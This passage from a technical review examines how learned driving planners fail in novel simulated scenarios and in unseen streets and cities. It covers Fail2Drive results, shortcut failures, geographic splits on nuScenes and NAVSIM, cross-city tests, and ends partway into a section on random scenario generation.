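| SimLingo | One camera, with a language model | 79.3 | 55.0 | 30.6 |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5 | 61.1 | 22.2 |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0 | 58.0 | 31.8 |
| PDMLite-F2D (rule-based) | True object positions | 97.0 | 95.3 | 1.8 |

The seven relative drops average 22.8 per cent, the figure Gerstenecker and colleagues give in their summary. In absolute terms, the average gap is 15.0 percentage points. The harmonic mean falls by 16.3 per cent on average and the driving score by only 8.6 per cent, because a car still earns part of the driving score on a route where it hits something.

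PlanT 2.0 has the highest score of the learned models on familiar routes and the largest drop on novel ones. Because it is a privileged planner, the failure lies in its learned planning rather than in perception. This is the best evidence in the table that better sensors alone would not close the gap. SimLingo builds on a model pretrained on a vast number of images and texts, but this evidently didn't protect it, since its drop is nearly as large.

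The drops differ much more between scenario groups than between models. For the four models with familiar scores above 70, the harmonic mean falls by an average of 53.6 per cent in the behaviour group, 33.6 per cent where the car must steer round something unfamiliar, 7.2 per cent where it must brake for something unfamiliar, and about 4 per cent in the robustness group. Gerstenecker and colleagues leave the three weaker models out of this analysis, which is sensible because relative changes from a low starting point are erratic. For example, Orion's harmonic mean in the steering group rose by 48 per cent on the novel routes, from about 23 to 34. Orion is very unlikely to have been better prepared for unfamiliar objects than for familiar ones, so either the new obstacles happened to suit it or the rise was luck.

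On their project page, Gerstenecker and colleagues write of "widespread overfitting". The familiar routes in Fail2Drive correspond to the fresh scenarios in the two-part split of the gap, so none of the drop from familiar to novel routes comes from memorising individual routes. Whether the drop counts as overfitting depends on the task, as it did with the two dummies. If the task is to handle CARLA's standard roadworks, the models have mostly learned it. If it is to get past obstacles in the road, their scores on familiar routes overstate their ability, and "overfitting" is a fair description. The individual failures show more clearly what the models learned instead.

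### Memorised patterns and untaught behaviour

The same drop can occur because a model learned the right manoeuvre but linked it to the wrong cue, or because its training never included the manoeuvre. More varied objects in the training data would help correct the wrong cue, but they wouldn't teach a car to wait if no example required waiting.

PlanT 2.0's response to traffic cones is the clearest case of a memorised pattern. In CARLA's standard roadworks, cones surround an obstruction in the car's lane, so the car has to change lanes. When Fail2Drive puts the roadworks where they don't obstruct the car, PlanT 2.0 still makes a full avoiding manoeuvre and risks hitting other traffic. It does the same for a single letterbox on the centre line. Gerstenecker and colleagues then removed the cones from roadworks that did block the lane, leaving only the large warning sign, and the planner's harmonic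 mean fell from 100 to 0.

PlanT 2.0 swerves for cones even when there is no obstruction, and fails to swerve for an obstruction that has no cones. It can change lanes and receives object positions from the simulator, so neither a missing manoeuvre nor poor perception explains these errors. The model uses cones as a shortcut for deciding when to swerve. The same researchers, who also developed PlanT 2.0, had already noticed its sensitivity to cones in open-loop tests.

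TransFuser++ seems to depend on the warning sign instead. Without it, the model's harmonic mean falls from an already poor 33 to 0. SimLingo's falls only from 76 to 56 when the roadworks change. SimLingo also slows down for roadworks beside its lane and prepares to move over, but usually carries on. The success rate does not capture such hesitation. In the robustness group, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 drove about 10 per cent slower on the novel routes than on the familiar ones, but this did not count as an infraction.

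All four of the stronger models score badly when obstacles are built from unfamiliar objects, with harmonic means between 11 and 23. In one case, the obstacle was clearly present in TransFuser++'s lidar data, but the model marked no object there and drove into it. Many of these objects come from the same source as CARLA's own, so an unusual graphic style is unlikely to explain the failures. The models can steer round a parked car but fail to do so for other objects of the same size in the same place, which also looks like a memorised pattern.

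An unfamiliar object doesn't always make learned driving models fail. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) placed fourteen different objects at the roadside, one at a time, so that each stuck out half a metre into the lane and left about eight metres free. Five learned models passed twelve of the fourteen cleanly in every run, including a trampoline and a playground slide. With that much room, a car needs at most a slight correction. The failures in Fail2Drive seem to start when the car has to make a real detour around the object.

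#### The road with no way through

In the blocked-road scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales fill the whole road for 60 seconds and then disappear. The car only has to stop, wait and drive on. PlanT 2.0's harmonic mean drops by 69.5 per cent, and that of TransFuser++, which performs best, drops by 26.7 per cent. In one run, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle across the road but still planned to continue at full speed.

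The obstacles in the training data always left a way past, so the models had no examples of waiting at one. This can't fully explain why models fail to stop, because some do stop. Bulat and colleagues used two parked cars to narrow a road in twelve steps until the gap closed completely, and ran each model three times at each width. At the four widths they classed as impassable, TransFuser++ stopped in all 12 runs and HiP-AD in 11, while SimLingo drove into the parked cars every time. The parked cars are standard CARLA objects, so TransFuser++ may have learned to stop for a gap that is too narrow only when familiar objects form it.

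Later work suggests that a model can learn the missing behaviour without practising the scenario. Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026), in *RoG-DAgger*, continued SimLingo's training by letting it drive in simulation, having a privileged planner take over around the moments when it was about to crash, and training it on the corrected driving. None of the training routes contained a fully blocked road, yet the retrained model slows down and stops for one, where SimLingo often keeps its speed and hits the vehicle. Zhong and colleagues suppose that the model learned a general habit of braking for obstacles. They give examples of the behaviour rather than a success rate for the scenario, but the result supports the view that the original failure came from gaps in the training data. SimLingo had learned from a driver that rarely got into dangerous situations, so it had seen few examples of recovering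 from them.

#### The wall painted with a road

The most extreme scenario puts a large wall across the road. In four of the five cases the wall shows a full-size photograph of a road, and in the fifth it shows bricks. The harmonic mean for each of the four stronger models falls from around 100 to 0, so none of them completed a single run cleanly. SimLingo tried to change lanes in front of one wall and hit it. At another, it followed the road in the photograph and correctly reported a vehicle in the picture.

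The photograph did fool SimLingo at that wall, and a human driver might also brake late there. But PlanT 2.0 uses no camera images, TransFuser++'s lidar measures the distance to the wall whatever is printed on it, and the brick wall has no deceptive picture. Every model failed at every wall, so the results can't show how much the picture matters, as they would have if a model had stopped for the bricks but hit the photographs. The wall is better understood as another blocked road, with an object even further from anything in the training data, and so mainly as a case of untaught behaviour.

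#### The animal in place of the pedestrian

When an animal crosses instead of a person, the right response is to brake, which the models have trained on many times. Gerstenecker and colleagues added 17 animals to the simulator. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ are more likely to respond correctly to a deer or a zebra than to a pig or a crocodile. HiP-AD tends to detect an animal as a pedestrian if its legs are clearly visible and look human, and it places the detection around the legs. The model has memorised what a pedestrian looks like in CARLA, and this is fairly useful for responding to animals to the extent that they look similar. The average drop of 7.2 per cent across the braking group is the best sign in Fail2Drive that something general carries over.

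In a related scenario, an ordinary car takes the right of way instead of an ambulance or police car. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 then collide more often, apparently because only emergency vehicles did this in training. Any road user who runs a priority sign is dangerous, so relying on the type of vehicle is another shortcut.

Some failures in the braking group are misleading. When Gerstenecker and colleagues covered stop signs with snow or stickers, SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6 to 33 per cent of runs. The model still recognised the signs but stopped too far before the line, which CARLA counts as not stopping.

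### What the pairs leave uncontrolled

A matched pair removes the influence of the street and the traffic, but the two routes can still differ in more than novelty. In three of the four behaviour classes, the familiar route has no hazard and the car just follows the road. In the fourth, the familiar route has roadworks and the novel one adds a pedestrian who steps out. The drop of 53.6 per cent in this group therefore comes from comparing an easy drive with a dangerous one. A model that had not overfitted to CARLA's patterns would also lose points if its braking or reactions were mediocre.

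The steering and braking groups give the fairer comparison because both halves contain the same general kind of hazard. Most of the familiar routes in the robustness group also have no hazard, but the comparison is still valid because the correct response is the same in both halves.

The rule-based planner's score fell only from 97.0 to 95.3 per cent on the novel routes, which shows that the scenarios can be solved. Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended the planner specifically to handle them, so the small drop doesn't show how much harder the routes are for a planner that was not prepared for them. The planner also reads the crocodile's position from the simulator, so its score doesn't measure how hard a crocodile is to recognise.

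The planner is also a less reliable check on new scenarios than one might expect. When Bulat and colleagues let a vending machine stick out into the lane, the planner touched it in all 36 runs, although at least 2.32 metres remained free for a car 1.84 metres wide. HiP-AD got past without contact in 20 of 36. The planner's success therefore shows that a route is passable, but its failure doesn't show that the route is impassable. TFv6 and BridgeDrive, which learned from the planner's driving, also hit the machine every time. Neither of the two faults described above fits this case well, and the models may have learned the planner's mistake.

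The driving score can be higher for a model that pushes through an obstacle than for one that correctly stops. At the impassable widths in the parked-car test, SimLingo pushed through and averaged 52.2, while the models that stopped in every run scored around 40 because they never finished the route. Fail2Drive mostly avoids this problem by removing the obstacle after a minute, so a car that waits can still earn a full score. The success rate is more reliable still because any collision counts as a failure.

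Scores also vary by chance. Bulat and colleagues ran one scenario five times with the same settings and got two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the simulated physics diverged. Averaging over 100 routes and three repetitions removes much of this variation, so a gap of 24 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. But PlanT 2.0's 58.0 per cent on the novel routes is not meaningfully better than HiP-AD's 56.7, and results for a single class, such as the wall with its five pairs, are even less reliable.

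Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in the simulator is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on the road. They don't claim that the scores carry over to real roads. CARLA's images only roughly resemble what a real camera would record of, say, a deer in fog. Even "necessary" may be too strong, since a model trained on real images could do badly in CARLA simply because the graphics differ from its training data. The argument is sound for models trained in CARLA, as all seven here were.

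Allowing pretrained models blurs the line between familiar and novel. A large vision-language model has surely processed thousands of pictures of deer, so for a driving system built on one, only having to brake for a deer in CARLA is new. This would be a serious objection if such systems had tiny gaps between their results on familiar and novel routes, but SimLingo, which is one of them, has one of the largest gaps.

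### Scores since April 2026

Several groups have since reported results on Fail2Drive. The table combines the results Ling and colleagues list for newer models with those of Zhong and colleagues. The last three columns show Fail2Drive success rates in per cent.

| Model | Bench2Drive driving score | Familiar | Novel | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeDrive | 96.3 | 95.0 | 75.0 | 21.1 |
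| TFv6 | 95.0 | 93.3 | 70.7 | 24.3 |
| BevAD | 88.1 | 83.3 | 68.7 | 17.6 |
| RoG-DAgger | 90.1 | 80.3 | 63.0 | 21.5 |
| AlignDrive | 89.1 | 75.7 | 62.7 | 17.2 |
| BLUE | 90.6 | 84.0 | 59.0 | 29.8 |

The best success rate on novel routes has risen from 61.1 to 75.0 per cent, but the relative drop from familiar to novel routes is much the same. BridgeDrive loses 21.1 per cent of its successes, compared with 22.2 per cent for TransFuser++. The newer models drive better on both kinds of route, but they are not noticeably better at transferring their skill from familiar routes to novel ones.

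RoG-DAgger is a partial exception. Compared with SimLingo, from which it was developed, it gained one point on familiar routes and eight on novel ones, so the gap shrank from 24.3 to 17.3 points. The gain on novel routes is well above the standard deviation there of 2.6 points over three training runs. Part of it may come from the newer vision-language model that Zhong and colleagues used. A comparison model built on the same vision-language model, but with a different rule for when the planner takes over, reached 58.3 per cent.

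BLUE shows that a Bench2Drive score can be a poor guide to performance in novel scenarios. It adds a small network to SimLingo that decides, for each camera frame, whether the model should describe the scene in words before acting. It beats BevAD on Bench2Drive but trails it by almost ten points on the novel routes. BridgeDrive is at the top of the table, but Fail2Drive's averages don't show that it never stopped for an impassable gap in the parked-car test and once pushed a parked car 55 metres along the road.

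Other groups leave the driving model as it is and add software that checks or corrects it during the drive. *AutoAgent0* (2026) tests each planned path against a set of rules and, if none passes, has a general vision-language model choose a recovery manoeuvre such as braking, reversing or going round. It improved all three driving models in the study, with larger gains in driving score on the novel routes, and nearly eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals. For Fail2Drive, the developers added detectors trained to find pedestrians and static obstacles, so how novel an object such as a crocodile still is to the system depends on the detectors' training data.

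### A public test as study material

Anyone can download Fail2Drive's 200 routes, run them as often as they like and submit the scores to the public list. Only the rules prevent a team from practising on them. Huang and colleagues give the first detailed account of a team working with the benchmark. Their system, ROSE-Drive, surrounds an unchanged driving model with programmed skills, such as passing an obstacle or waiting for a gap in traffic. AI coding agents examined records of its test drives and rewrote the skills where they had failed. The team used 68 of the routes for this and held back the other 132.

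No network weights changed, so it is debatable whether this counts as the training that the rules forbid. But Gerstenecker and colleagues intended the benchmark strictly as a held-out test, and it was no longer one for ROSE-Drive. The table shows success rates over familiar and novel routes combined, in per cent.

| Driving model | Alone | With ROSE-Drive, before work on Fail2Drive | With ROSE-Drive, after it |
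|---|---|---|---|
| AutoMoT | 64.0 | 82.0 | 89.0 |
| SimLingo | 67.2 | 80.0 | 92.0 |

The middle column is the one comparable with other teams' results. The method already helps a great deal there, and working with the benchmark then added 7 points for AutoMoT and 12 for SimLingo. With BridgeDrive as the driving model, the final version succeeds on 94 per cent of the novel routes, close to the 95.3 per cent achieved by the planner that gets all its information from the simulator.

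The coding agents raised the scores by finding and fixing real faults, not simply by memorising 68 routes. AutoMoT's success rate rose from 54 to 78 per cent on the routes used for revision, and by about as much, from 69 to 95 per cent, on those kept back. After the work on Fail2Drive, its driving score also rose from 44 to 52 on Longest6, a set of 36 long routes that the team never used for development.

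But the 132 routes come from the same benchmark as the 68 and use the same scenario classes. Once a team has studied a road blocked by trucks, a road blocked by hay bales is a new instance of a known type, as Bench2Drive's routes already were before Fail2Drive appeared. A score of 94 per cent is now a much better measure of how well a system handles these 17 classes than of how it would handle an eighteenth. Fail2Drive includes tools for building more scenarios by hand, and random generators can produce many new routes, but a person still has to think of each new class.

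## Testing in streets and cities the system has not seen

Testers have to invent new scenario classes, but they can test in new places by keeping some existing places out of the training data. The best-known recordings of real driving cover the same few districts many times and are split by time rather than by place, so a model could train on a street from one drive and be tested on the same street from another. The model can then use a familiar building or sign to retrieve a memorised layout instead of working out the layout from the current images, which does not help in a town it has not seen.

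### Maps recalled from training

Researchers documented the problem in online mapping, a perception task in which a model turns current sensor data into a small map of the lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings around the car. Most of this work uses either nuScenes, which has 1,000 short recordings covering only about 5 km² of Boston and Singapore, or Argoverse 2, which has recordings from six US cities.

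Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023) found in *Localization Is All You Evaluate* that 79 per cent of validation samples and 86 per cent of test samples in nuScenes lay within 5 metres of a training sample. The figures for Argoverse 2 were 45 and 42 per cent. They then drew new splits by hand, assigning each area to training, validation or testing and keeping the mix of residential and commercial districts similar in all three. The overlap fell to about 1 per cent in nuScenes and to zero in Argoverse 2.

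Accuracy, usually measured by mean average precision (mAP), also fell. mAP runs from 0 to 100, and a predicted line counts as correct if it lies close enough to the true one, with tolerances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres. The mAP of MapTRv2, the best camera-only model on nuScenes, dropped from 72.7 to 26.2 when Lilja and colleagues trained and tested it on the new split. On the larger Argoverse 2, it dropped from 65.3 to 55.2.

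Some of the drop could come from harder test streets, because a new split changes the test streets as well as the training streets. But other results suggest that the models memorise streets. Lilja and colleagues trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives, which added views of known streets but no new streets. Its accuracy rose by up to 24.9 points on the original split and by at most 0.7 on the geographic one. Another model, trained on the original split, drew road edges that were completely hidden in the images. *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026) sorted the original validation scenes by their overlap with the training streets. The score was 54.0 on scenes mostly outside those streets and 54.7 on a geographic split, so the geographic split is not unusually hard.

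Lilja and colleagues also held out whole cities or, in Singapore, whole districts. In this test, MapTRv2 averaged 21.4 on nuScenes, about five points less than on new streets in familiar areas. Most of the drop from its score on known streets came from moving to new streets rather than to a new city or district.

Mapping researchers have since partly moved away from the original split. *MapLightning* (2026) uses the split by Lilja and colleagues as its default, while *D2HDMap* (2026) uses a geographic split from StreamMapNet, an earlier mapping model. Some papers, such as *ReSMap* (2026), still use the original split for comparison with older work, and *PredMapNet* (2026) used it to decide which of its components helped. That is riskier than reporting one extra score, because a component may help only by improving the model's recall of places it saw in training. Researchers who detect cars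 and pedestrians also keep the original split, on the grounds that road users, unlike roads, move between drives.

KITScenes, a dataset that Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues (2026) present in *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving*, has the strictest test arrangement. They keep the test scenes at least 50 metres from the other scenes and publish none of the test maps, so developers can't privately tune a model against them.

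A car may be designed to look up the street in a stored map, but the models in these tests were meant to work without one. A map memorised in a network's weights is also much harder to correct after roadworks than a map in a file.

### Driving with the cameras off

A poor map doesn't always lead to poor driving, so the mapping results don't show whether planners benefit from remembered streets. To find out, it helps to first know how much a planner uses its cameras. Researchers measure this with a blind baseline. They remove the camera input, keep the vehicle's own state (its speed, acceleration and route command), and see how much of the score remains without sight.

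In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that planners in the nuScenes open-loop test relied mainly on the vehicle's own state, because most of the recorded driving was simple.

Later benchmarks tried to close this loophole. nuPlan combines recordings from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore with a simulator. NAVSIM takes the more demanding scenes from nuPlan data, shows the model one real moment and asks for a plan for the next four seconds. It then moves the car along that plan while the other traffic repeats its recorded movements. The result is a score out of 100:

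PDMS = (no collision) × (stays on the road) × (weighted average of safety margin, progress and comfort)

The first two terms multiply the rest, so leaving the road brings a scene's score to zero. NAVSIM is stricter than comparing paths, but it isn't fully closed-loop, because the model plans only once and never has to respond to the results.

Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, extended the blind baseline by giving the planner stored information about the place. They saved the internal representations that DrivoR, a leading camera-based model, produced from the training drives, along with the position of each. At test time they removed the current images and supplied up to ten stored representations from within 20 metres, most of them from drives weeks earlier or later. These can show where the road goes and whether it is usually crowded, but not whether a lorry is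 standing there now.

| What the planner receives besides the vehicle's state | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive routes completed without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.9 | 2.4% |
| A detailed stored map | 86.6 | Not tested |
| Memories of earlier drives | 91.1 | 9.5% |
| Current camera images | 93.7 | 30.5% |

On NAVSIM, the planner can get nearly all of its score from memory. It drives more slowly where traffic is likely, and the four-second test is too short for much to go wrong. The planner can also infer a good deal from the car's initial speed and acceleration. For example, if the human driver was already braking for a red light, the planner only has to keep braking.

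Bench2Drive, the closed-loop CARLA benchmark, is much harder to score well on. Its routes are longer and start from a standstill, so a planner cannot infer from the vehicle's state what the human was about to do. Löwens and colleagues also ran 21 safety tests with extra vehicles inserted in RealEngine, a simulator built from real scenes. The planner with memories scored 28.1, below the 39.2 it got with neither memories nor cameras. With so few tests the order could be chance, but remembering a street as empty does not help when a vehicle is parked there.

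*Driving on Memory* tests benchmarks and shows that knowing the place is enough to get a high NAVSIM score. It doesn't show that ordinary planners get their scores this way. A planner with working cameras can see the road layout and doesn't need to remember it.

### Whether planners remember the street

Löwens and colleagues tested whether DrivoR, a camera-based model, relied on memorised locations. They retrained it without any drives from Pittsburgh and tested it there on NAVSIM's second version, which adds artificially rendered views from positions the recording car never occupied. The score rose from 39.0 to 42.7. In CARLA, leaving two towns out of training raised the success rate in those towns from 24.1 to 27.7 per cent. They concluded that memorised locations were unlikely to be the main explanation for the model's performance.

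Three months later, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, reached a different conclusion with a better-controlled experiment. They found that 89.6 per cent of NAVSIM's test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene, and created a geographic split that reduces this to 0.2 per cent. They trained each model once on the original split and once on the geographic one, then compared the two versions on the same 7,941 scenes. Neither version had trained on those scenes, but the version from the original split had often trained on other drives through the same places.

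The table shows the scores. It also shows how many points the geographic version loses, separately for places where an original training drive had passed within 5 metres in the same direction and for all other places.

| Model | Original split | Geographic split | Loss at visited places | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive (cameras and lidar) | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| Latent TransFuser (cameras) | 81.0 | 77.2 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
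| DrivoR (cameras) | 93.2 | 89.7 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP (vehicle state only) | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Ego-MLP, a blind baseline, serves as a control. It can't recognise a street, so its small loss must come from other differences between the training sets, such as the mix of cities. The models with sensors lose more, and their losses occur at places where a training drive had passed. If the geographic training set were worse overall, they should do worse everywhere. Poh and colleagues traced Latent TransFuser's surprising gain at unvisited places to about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore.

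Testing both versions on the same scenes was necessary to see most of the effect. When Poh and colleagues tested each version on its own split's test set, as is normal for benchmarks, Latent TransFuser lost only 0.3 points and Ego-MLP gained 2.3.

Two of the planners also draw a map, which shows what they have memorised. About 65 per cent of the mapped area is out of the cameras' sight. The original version of DiffusionDrive drew the road there almost as accurately as the road in view, while the geographic version was clearly less accurate out of sight. In some scenes the original versions reproduced a place's map labels even where the images showed something different. The original versions kept their advantage when trained without the map task, so the planners had learned the places from the driving task alone.

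The loss of three to six points is much smaller than the drop in online mapping, but it comes mostly from scenes where the system failed completely. The share of scenes in which DiffusionDrive scored zero rose from 5.4 to 10.6 per cent, often because the car left the road.

Poh and colleagues also repeated the Pittsburgh experiment on recorded scenes. DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser each lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one in the other cities. Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so memorised streets cannot explain all of the other two models' loss there.

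The two teams' results are compatible. Löwens and colleagues tested one model, partly on rendered views, where remembering the recorded path may help less. They had only about 180 Pittsburgh scenes, so a rise of under four points may be noise. Nobody has yet shown whether the advantage disappears in rendered scenes. Poh and colleagues have the stronger evidence on the original recordings, which most published NAVSIM scores use, and their evidence includes results for DrivoR.

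### From nuPlan to German cities

Holding out a whole city is a more demanding test than holding out a few streets, but the result is harder to interpret. A new city may have different traffic rules, junctions and driving habits, and its data may come from different sensors or maps. For example, a planner trained in Boston might keep to the right in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. That error would come from distribution shift, not from memorising particular places. The simulated pairs of routes described earlier avoid this problem by keeping the street the same, which a test on new streets can't do.

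In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) took planners from the nuPlan cities and tested them in Munich, Stuttgart, Sindelfingen, Berlin and San Francisco. These planners read a map and the positions of other road users, not camera images, so the look of the buildings can't affect them. Drones recorded the scenes from above, capturing every road user. Recordings from a car's own sensors miss whatever is hidden behind a lorry, so a simulated car that leaves the recorded path may drive through space that only appears empty.

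Drone recordings contain no test car, so the team had to choose one. They cut the recordings into overlapping 18-second windows and accepted any car that exceeded 1 m/s and didn't overlap another road user. Each accepted car became the test car in its own scenario, with three seconds of history and 15 seconds to drive. The team converted the maps to nuPlan's format, replayed the human's driving, and discarded scenarios in which the replayed car collided, left the road or made too little progress. After a manual check, 1,182 scenarios remained, 490 of them from Sindelfingen.

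nuPlan's scoring limits didn't suit these streets. Under them, the human replay scored about 65, mostly because of manoeuvres that had in fact been safe. Canevaro and colleagues therefore loosened several limits, for example allowing a car to stray 3 metres outside the drivable area instead of 0.3, and the human score rose to about 90.

A second track tests recovery from disturbances. The simulator adds noise to the planner's acceleration and steering commands, either as independent jitter at every step or as a drift that persists for about half a second, like a gust of wind. The drift x follows

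x(next) = x − θxΔt + σ√Δt · ε

where Δt is the time step, ε is a fresh random number, σ sets the strength, and θ pulls the drift back towards zero. The planner has to keep correcting, often from positions that a human driver never got into.

The table gives nuPlan's closed-loop score, out of 100. In the columns for replayed traffic, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the test car does. In the columns for reacting traffic, other vehicles respond to the test car.

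| Driver | Method | nuPlan cities, replayed traffic | New cities, replayed traffic | New cities, reacting traffic | nuPlan cities, replayed traffic, strong drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recording | – | 96.4 | 90.7 | 71.6 | – |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.8 | 48.1 | 50.0 | 70.5 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.3 | 34.0 | 49.4 | 42.7 |
| PLUTO | Imitation, then rules | 92.9 | 36.7 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
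| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 37.5 | 49.4 | 52.9 |
| CaRL | Trial and reward | 93.9 | 72.6 | 70.3 | 87.1 |

The three planners that imitate human driving lose between 50 and 56 points in the new cities with replayed traffic. PDM-Closed loses 45 points, although it was not trained on the recordings and so cannot have memorised their streets. This suggests that most of the drop comes from unfamiliar conditions or harder scenarios. However, PDM-Closed's engineers may have tuned its rules to nuPlan, which would be another kind of overfitting. The extra 5 to 11 points that the imitation planners lose are at most a rough sign of how much imitation adds to the drop.

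The human replay is a weaker control than it looks. It never collides or leaves the road because the team removed the scenarios in which it did, and they considered its score when choosing the looser limits. Like the rule-based planner in Fail2Drive, it shows only that the scenarios can be driven. CaRL is a more useful control, since it also came from nuPlan and still scored 72.6.

Many of the low scores come from cars that hardly move. PLUTO covered less than a fifth of the human's distance in 47 per cent of the scenarios, and PDM-Closed did so in 33 per cent, although both avoided collisions about as often as CaRL. PLUTO's score also rose from 36.7 to 63.0 when the other vehicles reacted to it, so nearly half of its apparent drop came from traffic that never gave way.

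The planners did not score uniformly worse in European cities either. PDM-Closed scored 77.8 in San Francisco and 27.2 in Sindelfingen, while Diffusion Planner had its best score in Sindelfingen (49.2) and its worst in Munich (21.5). Over two-fifths of the scenarios are from Sindelfingen, so each planner's overall average depends heavily on its score there.

CaRL learned by trying out actions in simulation and receiving rewards for progress, safety and comfort. It had to recover from its own mistakes during training, which probably explains why it handles drift well. It may also have a scoring advantage, because its rewards closely match what nuPlan measures. Canevaro and colleagues say they have not yet separated these causes, or the effects of road layout, crowding and local driving habits.

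Their figures show that noise lowers scores less in new cities, although they write that it compounds the difficulty of a new city. Strong drift lowers Diffusion Planner's score by 37 points in the nuPlan cities but only 7 in the new ones, presumably because its score there is already low.

### Training in one city and driving in another

In *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026) trained camera-based planners in one city and tested them in another without further training ("zero-shot"). Their open-loop test on nuScenes measured how far, on average, the planned path was from the human driver's. A planner called LAW, with a standard image network, was off by 0.60 metres when trained and tested in Boston. When the same planner was tested in Singapore, its error rose to 5.86 metres and its collision rate rose from 0.32 to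 6.19 per cent. When LAW was trained in Singapore instead, its error increased only slightly, from 0.87 metres there to 1.11 in Boston.

How much a planner's error grows in a new city depends heavily on the model. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports results for a different planner, SparseDrive, trained only on Boston. Its error rose from 0.61 metres in Boston to between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three Singapore districts, which is about double rather than tenfold. Ratios of collision rates are even less reliable. SparseDrive's collision rate in one district was 51 times its rate in Boston, mainly because the Boston rate was only 0.01 per cent.

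The harder direction of transfer can also vary. Naeinian and colleagues describe the move from Boston to Singapore as consistently more severe than the reverse, and suggest left-hand traffic as a reason. But when they replaced the image network with I-JEPA and fine-tuned it, the error grew sixfold from Boston to Singapore and nearly eightfold from Singapore to Boston.

*Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* mainly proposes pretraining the image network on unlabelled driving pictures. With one version of I-JEPA, it reports that the error grew by a factor of only 1.2 from Boston to Singapore. However, the pictures came from nuScenes, and the paper mentions no restriction to the training city, so pretraining may have included pictures of Singapore. Several rows in the supplementary tables are also identical to the last digit for the home city and the new one,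 so they must be wrong for one of the two. A later version of the abstract leaves out the ratios and claims only that some of these pretraining methods can substantially reduce the loss in performance.

The NAVSIM results allow a fairer comparison because they cover four cities. The table shows scores for TransFuser, a planner that takes camera and lidar input, with a standard image network.

| Trained in | Tested in Las Vegas | Tested in Boston | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Singapore |
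|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four cities | 88.4 | 81.4 | 75.7 | 59.9 |
| Las Vegas | 89.2 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 45.3 |
| Boston | 75.3 | 73.3 | 53.6 | 41.5 |
| Pittsburgh | 68.8 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 43.0 |
| Singapore | 57.9 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 41.0 |

Comparing scores along a row mixes the effect of testing in a new city with the difficulty of each city. The planner trained in Boston scores higher in Las Vegas than in Boston, but this is hardly evidence that it is better suited to Las Vegas. Comparing scores down a column, as Poh and colleagues did, keeps the test scenes fixed and changes only the training.

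By that measure, the planner trained locally beats the best planner trained elsewhere by 14 points in Las Vegas and 6 in Boston. In Pittsburgh and Singapore, the Las Vegas planner beats the local one, probably because it had more training data. The training set has about 73 hours from Las Vegas and only 6 from Singapore.

The row for all four cities shows what the same planner can do when no city is new. It is an imperfect control because that planner also had more training data and had trained on many of the test streets. Naeinian and colleagues ran each experiment once and did not separate the effect of the city from that of its weather or light, so differences of a few points mean little. *CityGen* (2026) similarly tests two models in Boston, one trained on Singapore and the other on both cities. If its "full nuScenes dataset" includes all the Boston scenes, the second model was tested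 on scenes it had trained on, and the gap between the two models will look too large.

Another way to find out what a planner lacks is to let it adapt to the new city and see what improves. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) moved planners from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh and adapted them using a reward function, with no recordings of local human drivers. They did substantially better than unadapted planners in both cities, so at least part of the performance lost in the move could be recovered without copying how people drive there. It is unclear from this result whether the planners improved by unlearning Singapore's streets or by learning to drive on the right.

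How much a vehicle's performance in unseen places matters depends on its operational design domain (ODD). A robotaxi that operates only in Las Vegas doesn't need to drive in Munich, and memorising Las Vegas may help it, provided it detects when a street has changed. Most streets will be new to a car sold across a continent, so a score from the streets it trained on overstates how well it will drive.

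## Generating unseen scenarios at random

A city that researchers hold out of training is no longer unfamiliar once developers have studied a few rounds of results from it. A scenario generator, a program that turns random numbers into concrete scenarios, can supply new situations for every test. Unlike a pass in one of UTAC's hand-made scenarios, the pass rate on randomly drawn scenarios also estimates the pass rate across the whole set from which the tester drew them.

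### From a scenario class to a concrete test

The tester chooses a scenario class inside the vehicle's ODD, lists its free parameters and gives each one a range. Suppose the test car follows another car along a city street. The lead car moves into the next lane and reveals a pedestrian standing in the road. The tester might choose these ranges:

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Speed of both cars | 20 to 50 km/h |
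| Distance from the test car to the pedestrian at the reveal | 10 to 40 m |
| Pedestrian's position across the lane | Up to 0.8 m left or right of the centre |
| Pedestrian's height | 1.1 to 1.9 m |
| Time the lead car takes to change lanes | 1.5 to 4 s |

A computer draws a value for each parameter, which gives a concrete scenario. The tester discards any scenario that can't happen, such as one in which the lead car would run over the pedestrian before leaving the lane.

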